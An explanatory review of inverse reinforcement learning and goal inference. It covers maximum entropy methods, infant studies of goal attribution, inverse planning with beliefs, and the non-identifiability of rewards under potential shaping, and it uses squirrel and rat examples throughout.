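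Bayesian IRL treats departures from the best action as errors, but it calculates Q as if the agent will make no errors later. As a result, when there are several choices in a row, equally good routes can get different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes between two places. At the first junction a driver can take route 3 or a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. Bayesian IRL gives each road at the junction a probability of 50%, so route 3 gets 50% and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. On the return trip the junctions come in a different order, and the probabilities change.

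### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions, which gives each of the three routes a probability of one third. They keep Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the predicted feature counts match the observed ones. Many sets of path probabilities meet this requirement, so they choose the most evenly spread set, which is the one with the highest entropy. This avoids adding any preference that the counts don't require.

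Let f_ζ be the feature counts of a path ζ, and f̃ the average counts in the observed paths. The task is to maximise the entropy −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) while keeping Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃. Giving each feature a Lagrange multiplier θ and setting the derivative to zero makes log P(ζ) equal to θ·f_ζ plus a constant. Therefore

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}$$

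The multipliers act as reward weights, with β already multiplied in. To find them, the observer maximises the average log-probability of the observed paths, which is

$$L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$$

The slope of the first term is f̃. The slope of log Z is Σ f_ζ e^{θ·f_ζ}/Z, which is the average feature count that the model predicts. So

$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

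or observed counts minus predicted counts. If the agent meets a feature more often than the model predicts, the observer raises its weight.

In the squirrel example, each visit is a path, and the only feature is whether the squirrel chose the hazel. The weight θ is then β times the difference in reward between the patches, and the predicted share of hazel visits is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). In the table below, the observer starts at θ = 0 and at each step adds to θ four times the gap between the observed and predicted shares.

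| Step | θ | Predicted share | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 38.0 points |
| 1 | 1.52 | 82.1% | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 1.76 | 85.3% | 2.7 points |
| 3 | 1.87 | 86.6% | 1.4 points |
| 4 | 1.92 | 87.2% | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1.99 | 88.0% | under 0.1 points |

The gap closes at θ = log(0.88/0.12) = 1.99. With one choice between two options, the observer could have calculated this directly. The loop is needed when choices affect later ones, and predicting the counts is then the hard part. Twenty junctions with two exits each make over a million paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the end to find the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find how often the agent is expected to visit each state.

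The maximum entropy method was tested on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose trips covered over 100,000 miles of a network with more than 300,000 road segments. The model described routes using 22 features, such as miles of motorway and the number of hard left turns. It was then given the start and destination of trips not used in the fitting. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model, 75.3% for the margin method, and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore improved the match, but speed alone accounted for most of it. The models differed more in the probabilities they assigned to the real routes, which were on average about 2.9 times as high under the maximum entropy model as under the action-by-action model.

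Counting whole paths also has a drawback. If routes 1 and 2 differed only in which side of a tree they passed, it would be odd to expect two thirds of drivers to take one or the other. Which model is better depends on whether the agent compares complete routes or decides at each junction.

### Choice and luck

The 2008 method also has trouble when actions have uncertain results, because the entropy of a path includes luck as well as choice. Suppose the squirrel can take a nut worth 1 or search a hollow log that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2, so that both are worth 1 on average. The path model gives the nut a weight of e¹ = 2.72 and the log a weight of ½e⁰ + ½e² = 4.19, so it predicts that the squirrel will search the log 61% of the time. An observer using this model who saw the squirrel choose each equally often would wrongly conclude that it disliked the log.

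In 2010 Ziebart corrected this with *maximum causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. Its solution, in the form that Rawat and Rust give (with β again multiplied into the reward), is the softmax policy with

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

The nut and the log now each have a probability of 50%. The three routes still have a probability of one third each, because V is higher at a junction with more good exits. The gradient is still the observed counts minus the predicted counts.

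### What the noise is

Econometricians had reached the same equations with *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which the agent takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The term ε(a) stands for whatever the observer can't see, such as a hawk in the hazel. The standard model draws each ε independently from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that two models of choice predict the same behaviour. In one, the agent adds Gumbel noise to the value Q of each option and picks the highest total. In the other, the agent is rewarded for the entropy of its own policy. Both agents choose each option with softmax probability, and both have an expected value of log Σ e^Q (when the noise averages zero). Because they assign the same value to every state, they also value the future equally, so they behave identically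 and cannot be distinguished by any record of states and actions, however long.

The models still explain the 12 visits to the oak differently. Either something hidden outweighed the hazel's lead of 1.99 on those visits, or the squirrel likes variety. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their policies. But Ziebart's derivation doesn't require them to, because maximum entropy can be a rule that an observer follows to avoid unsupported predictions.

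Chalk, Tkačik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, use a third account, in which the agent is penalised for using information about its situation. Under their formula, a squirrel that faced exactly the same clearing each time would not need this information, so it would always choose the better patch. The 12 visits would suggest that the better patch changes and the squirrel doesn't always check.

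An experimenter could test these explanations by changing the clearing. Keeping out hawks and equalising the smells should push the hazel's share of visits towards 100% if hidden influences explain the oak visits, but leave it near 88% if the squirrel likes variety. The answer also matters to anyone who wants to help the squirrel, since steering it to the hazel every time would correct its mistakes if the oak visits are errors, but send it towards the hawk if it visits the oak to avoid one.

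The Gumbel assumption is used mainly because it gives simple formulas. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive, along with the assumption that the hidden influences are independent from one moment to the next. Independence would fail, for example, if one of those influences were a hawk that stayed all week.

### Learning the features

The methods so far require someone to choose the features. If taxi drivers avoid a street because of its potholes and no feature records potholes, the learned reward will penalise some other feature of the street. A neural network can instead learn a reward from a raw description of the state, such as an image. The gradient has the same form, except that the derivatives of the reward with respect to the network's weights replace the feature counts.

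When the states are images, there are too many of them for a backward and forward pass. *Guided cost learning*, a 2016 method that Rawat and Rust describe, instead estimates the predicted behaviour from samples. It runs the current policy, reweights the results to correct for the policy's imperfections, and improves the policy only a little between changes to the reward.

Another 2016 method, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains one network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and trains the learner to make the two hard to tell apart. The method doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities, but what the learner acquires depends on the environment in which it trained. In 2018, Fu and colleagues showed that a simulated four-legged "ant" trained this way failed completely when they disabled two of its legs. They also trained a version of the network with a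 separate term for how useful a state is in reaching other states, so that the rest of the network could represent the reward alone. With that reward, the disabled ant learned a new way to crawl. Their proof that this recovers the reward applies only if the result of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone.

Networks are also harder to interpret. Ziebart and colleagues could report that drivers treated each extra road segment as if it added 1.4 seconds to the trip. To get comparable numbers from a network that had learned travel choices, Liang and colleagues (2025) had to train a simple choice model to imitate it.

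### What it costs

Each iteration of the loop includes solving a planning problem. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in a standard exact step grows with the cube of the number of states. If a state consists of six measurements, each divided into ten levels, there are a million states, and one step could take around 10^18 operations.

Several methods reduce the computation needed. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) replaced Abbeel and Ng's loop with a single linear program that ran up to 100 times as fast as earlier methods. In economics, Hotz and Miller found in 1993 that the observer can read differences in Q directly from the logarithms of choice frequencies, as with log(0.88/0.12), without solving the planning problem again for every guess. This works less well for states that the agent rarely visits, where the frequencies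 are unreliable. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that speeds up estimation by up to 1,000 times and allows neural network rewards.

*Model-free* methods save effort by using recorded transitions directly, without estimating their probabilities. They assume that the agent's expectations match what tends to happen. A squirrel that avoids a hazel tree because it wrongly believes there is a hawk in it would therefore seem to dislike hazelnuts.

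The amount of data needed is harder to state, because theoretical guarantees and practical results differ so much. With ten features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, Abbeel and Ng's formula shows that about 12,000 demonstrations are enough to be 95% sure of success. In their car simulation, two minutes of demonstrated driving was enough. The formula covers the worst case, and it guarantees only good performance, not recovery of the right reward.

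*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) narrows this gap by proving that for maximum entropy methods, the excess error in predicted behaviour falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Ten times as much data is therefore enough to cut the error by a factor of ten. Under earlier guarantees for IRL, the error fell in proportion to 1/√n, so the same improvement took 100 times as much data. The squared error in the reward weights also falls in proportion to 1/n. In the squirrel example, the standard error of θ falls from about 0.31 after 100 visits to about 0.15 after 400, so its square falls to about a quarter.

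They also prove that no method can learn the weights at a faster rate when each action has only one possible result and the observer's list of candidate rewards includes the true one. If the list doesn't include it, their guarantee still holds, but the estimate approaches the best reward on the list instead. The guarantee also requires that the reward be a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, and that different weights produce distinguishable behaviour. The last condition often fails, because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

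When actions have uncertain results, the two ways of fitting a maximum entropy model are no longer equivalent. Matching feature counts is still an optimisation problem with a single peak, so a computer can find the best answer. Maximising the probability of the observed choices may use the data better, but that problem can have many peaks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be practical to compute and also use data as efficiently as possible.

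They also compare IRL with copying the policy directly. Leaving computing time aside, IRL is better when a few weights describe the reward but the behaviour is complicated, as with a taxi driver who wants to save time and avoid hard left turns. Copying is better when the behaviour follows a simple rule that no reward on the observer's list would produce.

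## How are goals and beliefs inferred from a few actions?

It took 100 visits to estimate how much the squirrel prefers the hazel, but someone watching a single visit can often guess after a few steps which tree it is heading for. This question is narrower because it concerns only the squirrel's goal on one trip. The watcher also knows a lot before the squirrel moves, such as which trees are nearby and that animals don't usually take the long way round. Even infants who can't yet talk seem to expect animals to avoid detours.

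### What infants expect

Psychologists can't ask infants what they think someone is doing, so they measure how long infants look. Infants lose interest in an event they have seen many times and look longer when something unexpected happens.

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a person reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) recounts that infants of 6 and 9 months looked longer when the person reached for the other toy in the same place than when she reached for the original toy in its new place. They seem to have expected her to want the same toy. Nine-month-olds who saw an inanimate object the size of an arm touch the toy did not show this pattern.

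Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that the infants may only have linked the hand with the toy, without understanding that the person reached *in order to* get it. A stricter test is whether infants expect an action to change when it stops being useful.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants were used to this, the researchers removed the rectangle. The small circle then either made the same jump over nothing or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new. In a control version, the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump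 never had a purpose. Infants who had watched this version did not look longer at the jump. A 1999 follow-up found the same results in 9-month-olds, but 6-month-olds did not seem to expect the straight path.

In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) suggest that infants use the principle that a goal explains an action only if the action is "the most justifiable action towards that goal state" that the physical situation allows. The principle connects the action, the goal and the surroundings, so an observer who knows two of them can guess the third. In one experiment that Csibra describes, 12-month-olds watched a big ball follow a small one but never saw it catch the small ball. The big ball went round a barrier whose gap was too narrow for it. When the researchers widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the big ball still took the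 detour.

More recent experiments have found similar effects. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for an average of 10.3 seconds when an agent chose the harder of two ways to reach a goal, and 8.1 seconds when it chose the easier one. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 infants aged 12 months looked longer at a needless detour than at a direct approach. The results were about 324 times as probable if infants expect efficiency as if they don't. Younger infants may expect efficiency from hands, even if they don't expect it from circles. In *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants aged 6 to 8 months looked longer when an arm moved other objects unnecessarily than when it snaked around them in a way no real arm could.

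Looking times are noisy, and psychologists have long argued about whether they measure surprise or just a response to something eye-catching. The control with the misplaced rectangle helps distinguish these explanations, because both groups of infants saw the same two test films and only their earlier experience differed.

### Running a planner backwards

*Inverse planning* turns the expectation of efficiency into a calculation. It works like Bayesian IRL, but with a short list of possible goals in place of a whole space of reward functions:

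$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions})\;\propto\;P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal})\;P(\text{goal})$$

where P(actions | goal) comes from a planner, usually a Boltzmann-rational one, and all the probabilities take the surroundings as known.

Suppose the squirrel is running along a fence. At the end of the fence, the hazel is to the left and the oak is to the right, and the observer thinks they are equally likely goals. Each step along the fence is just as probable for a squirrel going to the hazel as for one going to the oak, so the odds are still even after ten steps. The squirrel then jumps down and takes two steps to the left. Each of these steps has a probability of 0.8 if it wants the hazel and 0.2 if it wants the oak, so each multiplies the odds in favour of the hazel by four. The odds are now 16 to 1 for the hazel, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

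The figures 0.8 and 0.2 come from the planner. If the planner scores a trip by its number of steps, a step in the wrong direction adds 2, because the squirrel has to come back. With β = 0.69, the softmax formula gives the right direction a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2 × 0.69)) = 0.8. If the observer thinks the squirrel is more careful, with β = 2, this rises to 0.98, and the same two steps give odds of about 3,000 to 1. The observer's confidence therefore depends heavily on how rational they assume the squirrel is.

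The inference also depends on the prior. An observer who remembered that the squirrel chose the hazel on 88 of its last 100 visits would, after the two steps, put the probability that it was heading for the hazel above 99%. An observer who initially thought the oak 16 times as likely as the hazel would only reach even odds.

### Do people reason like this?

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared this calculation with people's judgements. They showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving around a grid with a wall and three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and told them that each dot was an intelligent alien moving towards one of the goals. Each animation stopped before the alien arrived, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

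In some animations the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. If the alien went round the wall instead, viewers thought B was less likely to be its goal than when it made the same movements round a solid wall. Inverse planning explains this, because an alien heading for B would probably have used the gap.

Baker and colleagues tried several versions of the calculation, which differed in what sort of goals the observer expects:

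- A *fixed-goal* model assumes that the alien pursues one goal throughout, so any detour is a mistake.
- A *changing-goal* model allows some probability, after each step, that the alien switches to another goal.
- A *subgoal* model allows the alien to visit one other place on the way.
- A *heuristic* skips most of the work and assumes that the alien wants whatever its latest move took it towards.

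They ran two more experiments. In one, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In the other, 23 people saw an alien reach a goal from one or more starting places, and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new one. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

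| Model | Judging the goal so far | Judging it in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most paths had an obvious destination. It failed when the latest moves served two goals equally well. In some of these cases the alien had earlier gone round the wall instead of through the gap, and people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The heuristic rated the two about equal because it does not use the earlier moves.

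In the third experiment, some aliens detoured through the same square from several starting places. People inferred that such an alien meant to visit the square and would do so again. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. In the changing-goal model, the detours were changes of mind, and it predicted that more would occur at random.

An observer could explain any path perfectly by assuming enough subgoals. The subgoal model avoids this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so a small wobble is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of a subgoal. But a large detour that the alien makes repeatedly is so unlikely to be a mistake that a subgoal is the better explanation.

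These correlations are high, but Baker and colleagues fitted the models' parameters to the ratings (with a check against overfitting), and no single model was best in all three experiments. The researchers had set the task, so they could see which kind of goal suited it. A machine watching somebody cross a street would have to work out whether to look for errands or changes of mind. Infants also seem to have some expectations about this. According to *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Duh and Wang found that 14-month-olds attributed a goal to a person who later switched objects, but only if the person's first three choices had all been the same.

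Like Heider and Simmel's film, these experiments are evidence about observers, since the "aliens" had no goals of their own.

Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, had people predict the movements of an agent whose program used a goal to choose its moves. Players collected coins while avoiding a monster that was attracted to blue trees, red ground or the player's own character. The monster's preference stayed the same from game to game, but the map changed, so memorising its movements was of limited use. In the first experiment, 99.3% of the 150 players rated the monster's preferences more accurately than chance. A model that calculated the monster's best move from its goal predicted the players' guesses better than models that learned which moves it tended to make. Combining the two approaches improved the predictions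 further, with an average weight of 0.87 on the goal-based model.

This is good evidence that people use goals to predict behaviour in new places. It is weaker evidence about how they infer those goals, because Wise and colleagues gave the goal-based model the monster's true preference. They built a separate model of how players worked out the preference from the monster's moves. It fit better than the alternative models but explained little of the variation in the players' ratings (adjusted R² = 0.09).

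### Adding beliefs

All of these models assume that the agent knows where everything is. In an MDP, the agent always knows the current state, so the observer doesn't need to infer the agent's beliefs.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem of inferring goals and beliefs from a few actions. A student leaves his office to get lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, while a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

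If the student had known where the trucks were, this walk would have been a waste of time, because he could have stopped at the Korean truck or carried on to the Lebanese one. People who watched the animation judged that he wanted Mexican food most and had thought the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

To represent this, Baker and colleagues used a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent doesn't know the state, but has a probability for each possibility, such as a 60% chance that the Mexican truck is in the far spot. It updates these probabilities when it sees something, and it can plan to go and look. For a single step, the observer's calculation is

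$$P(B_0,B_1,D,O,S\mid A)\;\propto\;P(A\mid B_1,D)\;P(B_1\mid O,B_0)\;P(O\mid S)\;P(B_0,D,S)$$

Reading from the right, the observer starts with a prior over the student's initial beliefs B₀, his desires D and the situation S. The situation determines what the student can see, O, through his line of sight. He then updates his beliefs to B₁ based on what he sees. His new beliefs and his desires determine his action A, again with a softmax.

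Beliefs and desires have to be inferred together because a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief, and vice versa. Suppose walking round the building lowers the student's utility by 2. If he values Mexican food 4 units more than Korean, the walk is worthwhile when he thinks there is at least a 50% chance of finding it. If he values it 10 units more, a 20% chance is enough. Someone who sees him set off can't tell whether he has a mild preference and a confident belief or a strong preference and a doubtful belief. The length of the walk and what he does when he gets there help to distinguish the two.

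Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. Baker and colleagues had produced 78 but left out five that made no sense for a rational agent. They compared the full model with one in which the student always knows the truth, one in which walking takes no effort, and a set of cues based only on the direction of movement.

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings of desires | Correlation with people's ratings of beliefs |
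|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs also made the model worse at inferring desires, because it had to treat the walk round the building as a mistake. Predictions from the movement cues matched people's ratings of beliefs nearly as well as the full model's did, but they mostly fell into two clusters and missed the differences within each. The 0.91 is also less impressive than it looks, because within each of the seven types of scenario, such as "looks round the building and comes back", the model's predictions for desires had almost no relation to the differences in people's ratings. For beliefs, the relation was modest.

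A second experiment gives better evidence for the full model. Observers had to infer the locations of three food carts from an agent's movements. They knew that the agent liked cart A best, then B, then C, and that A and B might be closed. In one animation the agent looked at the north spot, went on to the west spot, and came back to the north. People concluded that B was in the north and A in the west, which makes sense if the agent kept looking for A, found it closed and settled for B. Across 19 scenarios, the full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a model based on movement cues, even though Baker and colleagues had fitted 48 separate weights for the cues.

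It is less clear when children start to reason about false beliefs. Csibra and Gergely argue that infants can make sense of the jumping circle from the obstacle and the end point, without attributing beliefs or desires to it. They admit that their experiments can't rule out that infants attribute them anyway. Their simpler explanation doesn't work when someone acts on a mistake, as the student did. A well-known 2007 study used eye movements to argue that two-year-olds expect people to act on false beliefs. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated it with 160 children, and two of the original researchers took part. They found no evidence that the children anticipated the person's actions at all, so the test probably can't show what children that age think about beliefs.

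### Learning from failed plans

The student planned well from bad information, but people can also plan badly even when they are well informed. Csibra describes a 1995 experiment by Meltzoff, in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something with an unfamiliar object. When the children got the object, they did what the adult had been trying to do instead of copying the failed attempt.

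Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, wanted a program that could infer an agent's goals from a few actions. One of their tests is a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key works only once. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. It picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and uses the key on the first door towards the blue one. It is then stuck, because it should have collected two other keys first.

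Some earlier methods assume that the agent's goal is always achievable. Once the agent is stuck and can no longer reach the blue gem, these methods have to rule it out, even though it is the agent's actual goal. A Boltzmann-rational model can keep the blue gem as a possible goal, but it treats the blunder as a series of unrelated slips by an agent who knew the best route all along.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suppose instead that the agent never worked out the whole route. It looks ahead for a while, picks a promising place to get to, goes there, and then plans again. The model draws the amount of looking ahead at random, with medium amounts the most common. During the search, the agent considers a state s with probability

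$$P(s)\;\propto\;\exp\{-[c(s)+h(s,g)]/T\}$$

where c(s) is the cost of getting there, h(s,g) is a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal g, and T is the amount of noise. An agent that judges distance as if the doors weren't there could easily decide that the spot behind the first door is a good place to be. Wasting the key is then a natural result of wanting the blue gem and not thinking far enough ahead.

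The program keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, the program gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move. It drops guesses that have become very unlikely and copies the good ones. It plans further only when the agent reaches the end of a guessed plan or departs from it, so it never has to work out what to do in every possible state. In the example, all three gems were still plausible when the agent took the key. The program ruled out red when the agent passed the red gem's door, and inferred that the goal was blue when the agent unlocked the door.

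Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method with Bayesian IRL on four tasks. They also gave a second version of Bayesian IRL the agent's whole path in advance, an unfair advantage that let it focus its computation on the states that mattered. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and its average computing time per step.

| Task | Possible goals | Partial planning | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance view |
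|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (125 states) | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (about 10⁵ states) | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks (about 10⁵ states) | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Cyberattacks on servers (about 10³⁰ states) | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

In the maze and the cyberattack task, ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing, because it ran out of steps before it found a usable policy. In the tiny taxi task, it could finish, and it was faster and more accurate than partial planning. With the advance view, it was more accurate than partial planning on all four tasks by this point in the path. Most of partial planning's advantage in accuracy therefore seems to come from planning with less computation. However, partial planning tended to recognise goals sooner, and after a quarter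 of the path it beat even the version with the advance view on three of the four tasks.

The new method also had an advantage because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the imperfect paths with the same model of partial planning that the method uses. To see how much this mattered, they tried the method on other kinds of agents. When five people did the planning, it still ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the word task. Its accuracy in the word task fell to 43% when the agents used a much cruder guess at the distance to the goal.

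The new method's guesses were also more like people's. Eight people watched ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the new method's and 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL with the advance view. In one path, the agent seemed to be heading for the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key. People then switched their guess to the blue gem. Bayesian IRL still favoured yellow, because it assumes each action has an independent chance of error, which makes undoing the last few steps a fairly ordinary mistake.

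### What the observer has to supply

The methods need only a few actions because the observer supplies the other information, starting with the list of possible goals. If there is a bird feeder just beyond the hazel, the squirrel's two steps to the left are equally good evidence for both. With the feeder on the list and equal priors, the probability of the hazel is 48%. If the observer didn't think of the feeder, the probability is still 94%, and nothing in the calculation shows that a goal is missing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people's possible goals are endless, and that many are only steps towards other goals.

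The observer also needs an accurate model of the surroundings. An alien that ignores the gap in the wall probably doesn't want B, unless the gap is too small for it. Baker and colleagues gave their 2009 models the layout of the grid, the penalty for each move and the rule that moves always succeed. They thought it plausible that people make similar assumptions, but said this still needed testing. Their viewers also knew from the instructions that the dots were agents. Some researchers now have language models build the planning model instead of writing it by hand, but the result may still be wrong.

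Finally, the planner has to resemble how the agent chooses. A planner with random slips and short-sighted search can reproduce some human failings, but not a systematic bias such as always underestimating how long things take. More realistic planners also tend to need more computation. Baker and colleagues note that finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general, and their food-truck scenes were small enough for approximate methods. In the cyberattack task, where the agent knew everything, Bayesian IRL needed about five hours of computation before it could process the first move.

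## How far does behaviour fix the goal of a rational agent?

Many reward functions usually fit an agent's behaviour, even if the observer knows exactly how the agent plans, considers every possible reward function and can watch for ever. An observer without these advantages can also misjudge how the agent plans or fail to consider its real goal.

### A rat in a T-maze

A hypothetical rat runs north up the stem of a T-shaped maze. On nine trials out of ten it turns left into the west arm, where there is food. On the other trial it turns right into the east arm, which is empty. The observer knows that the rat is Boltzmann-rational, with inverse temperature β = 1 and discount factor γ = 0.9.

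The odds of a left turn are 9 to 1, so turning left must be worth log 9 = 2.20 more to the rat than turning right. If the rat wants the food, which it eats one step after it turns, the food must be worth 2.44, because a discount factor of 0.9 per step reduces that to 2.20. But the rat might instead care nothing for the food and value the left turn itself at 2.20.

The observer could even choose a reward without considering what the rat wants, by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. Turning left then gets log 0.9 = −0.105 and turning right gets log 0.1 = −2.303, which the softmax converts back into 90% and 10%. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward perfectly fits any behaviour, however many steps it has. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every state has a long-run value of zero and the agent has no reason to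 look ahead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that IRL with rewards of this form is equivalent to copying the policy directly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the observer has found out what the rat wants.

Now suppose the experimenter moves the stem to the other side of the maze, so that the rat arrives from the north and the food is on its right. (The model treats the junction as the same state in both mazes and changes only where each turn leads.)

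| Reward function | Turning left | Turning right | Being in the west arm | Left turns from the south | Left turns from the north |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the food | 0 | 0 | 2.44 | 90% | 10% |
| Likes turning left | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Some of each | 1.10 | 0 | 1.22 | 90% | 50% |
| Log of the probability | −0.105 | −2.303 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

No number of further trials from the south could separate these rewards, but a few trials from the north would rule some of them out. (Outcome devaluation could help too.)

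An observer who knows β can use the rat's occasional right turns to work out how much more rewarding it finds turning left than turning right. If the rat were perfectly rational and always turned left, any positive reward for turning left, with zero for turning right, would fit its behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

### Potential shaping

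The rewards in the table differ only by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Give every state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole path, the new terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. When the agent heads for a state s′, it receives γΦ(s′). One step later it loses Φ(s′), which discounting by γ makes equal to the amount it received. Kang gives a short proof that shaping also leaves the behaviour of Boltzmann-rational agents unchanged. Shaping lowers the Q of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), and the softmax depends only on the differences in Q between actions.

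In the T-maze, a potential of 2.44 in the west arm and zero elsewhere turns "wants the food" into "likes turning left". The rat receives 0.9 × 2.44 = 2.20 for turning left, then loses 2.44 in the west arm, which cancels the value of the food. Adding a potential of 2.303 at the junction gives the log-probability reward.

Cao and colleagues prove that every reward function that fits the observed policy is a shaped version of the log-probability reward. This follows because, for any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the policy. Kang notes that Magnac and Thesmar proved essentially the same result for econometric models in 2002.

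Shaping becomes a problem when the environment changes. The reward that shaping adds for turning left, and later subtracts, depends on P, the probabilities of where a left turn leads. An observer who infers a single reward for turning left can't tell how much of it comes from shaping. When the rat comes from the north, a left turn leads to the east arm. A model with the old reward still adds the shaping reward for turning left, but the rat never reaches the place where it would be subtracted. The model therefore wrongly predicts that a hungry rat will turn away from the food. If the shaping reward depended on which arm the rat entered, it would cancel in both mazes, but behaviour in the first maze fits either version.

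Cao and colleagues also show how to count how much of the reward the policy leaves undetermined. A grid of 100 squares with four moves from each has 400 rewards to find, but the policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square add up to 1. The missing 100 are the potentials, one for each square. Watching the agent for longer makes the estimates of the 300 numbers more precise but doesn't add any new ones.

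### Assuming part of the answer

Econometricians usually supply the missing numbers by assuming they know the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in each state. In the grid, this leaves 300 unknown rewards and 300 observations.

Kang shows how the rest follows. In a softmax policy, the log-probability of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s). Applying this to the anchor action a_s gives

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s')-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$$

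where everything except V is known. There is one equation for each state, so the observer can solve them for V, use the choice probabilities to find Q for the other actions, and subtract the discounted future value to get their rewards.

Choosing the anchor is difficult. Once the rat is in the west arm, it has only one thing to do, so the observer would have to assume a value for eating the food. If the observer assumes zero, they will conclude that the rat likes turning left. If they assume 2.44, they will conclude that it wants the food. Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". They have different uses in mind. Any anchor can fit the behaviour in the original maze perfectly, but a wrong one can give wrong predictions about a new maze.

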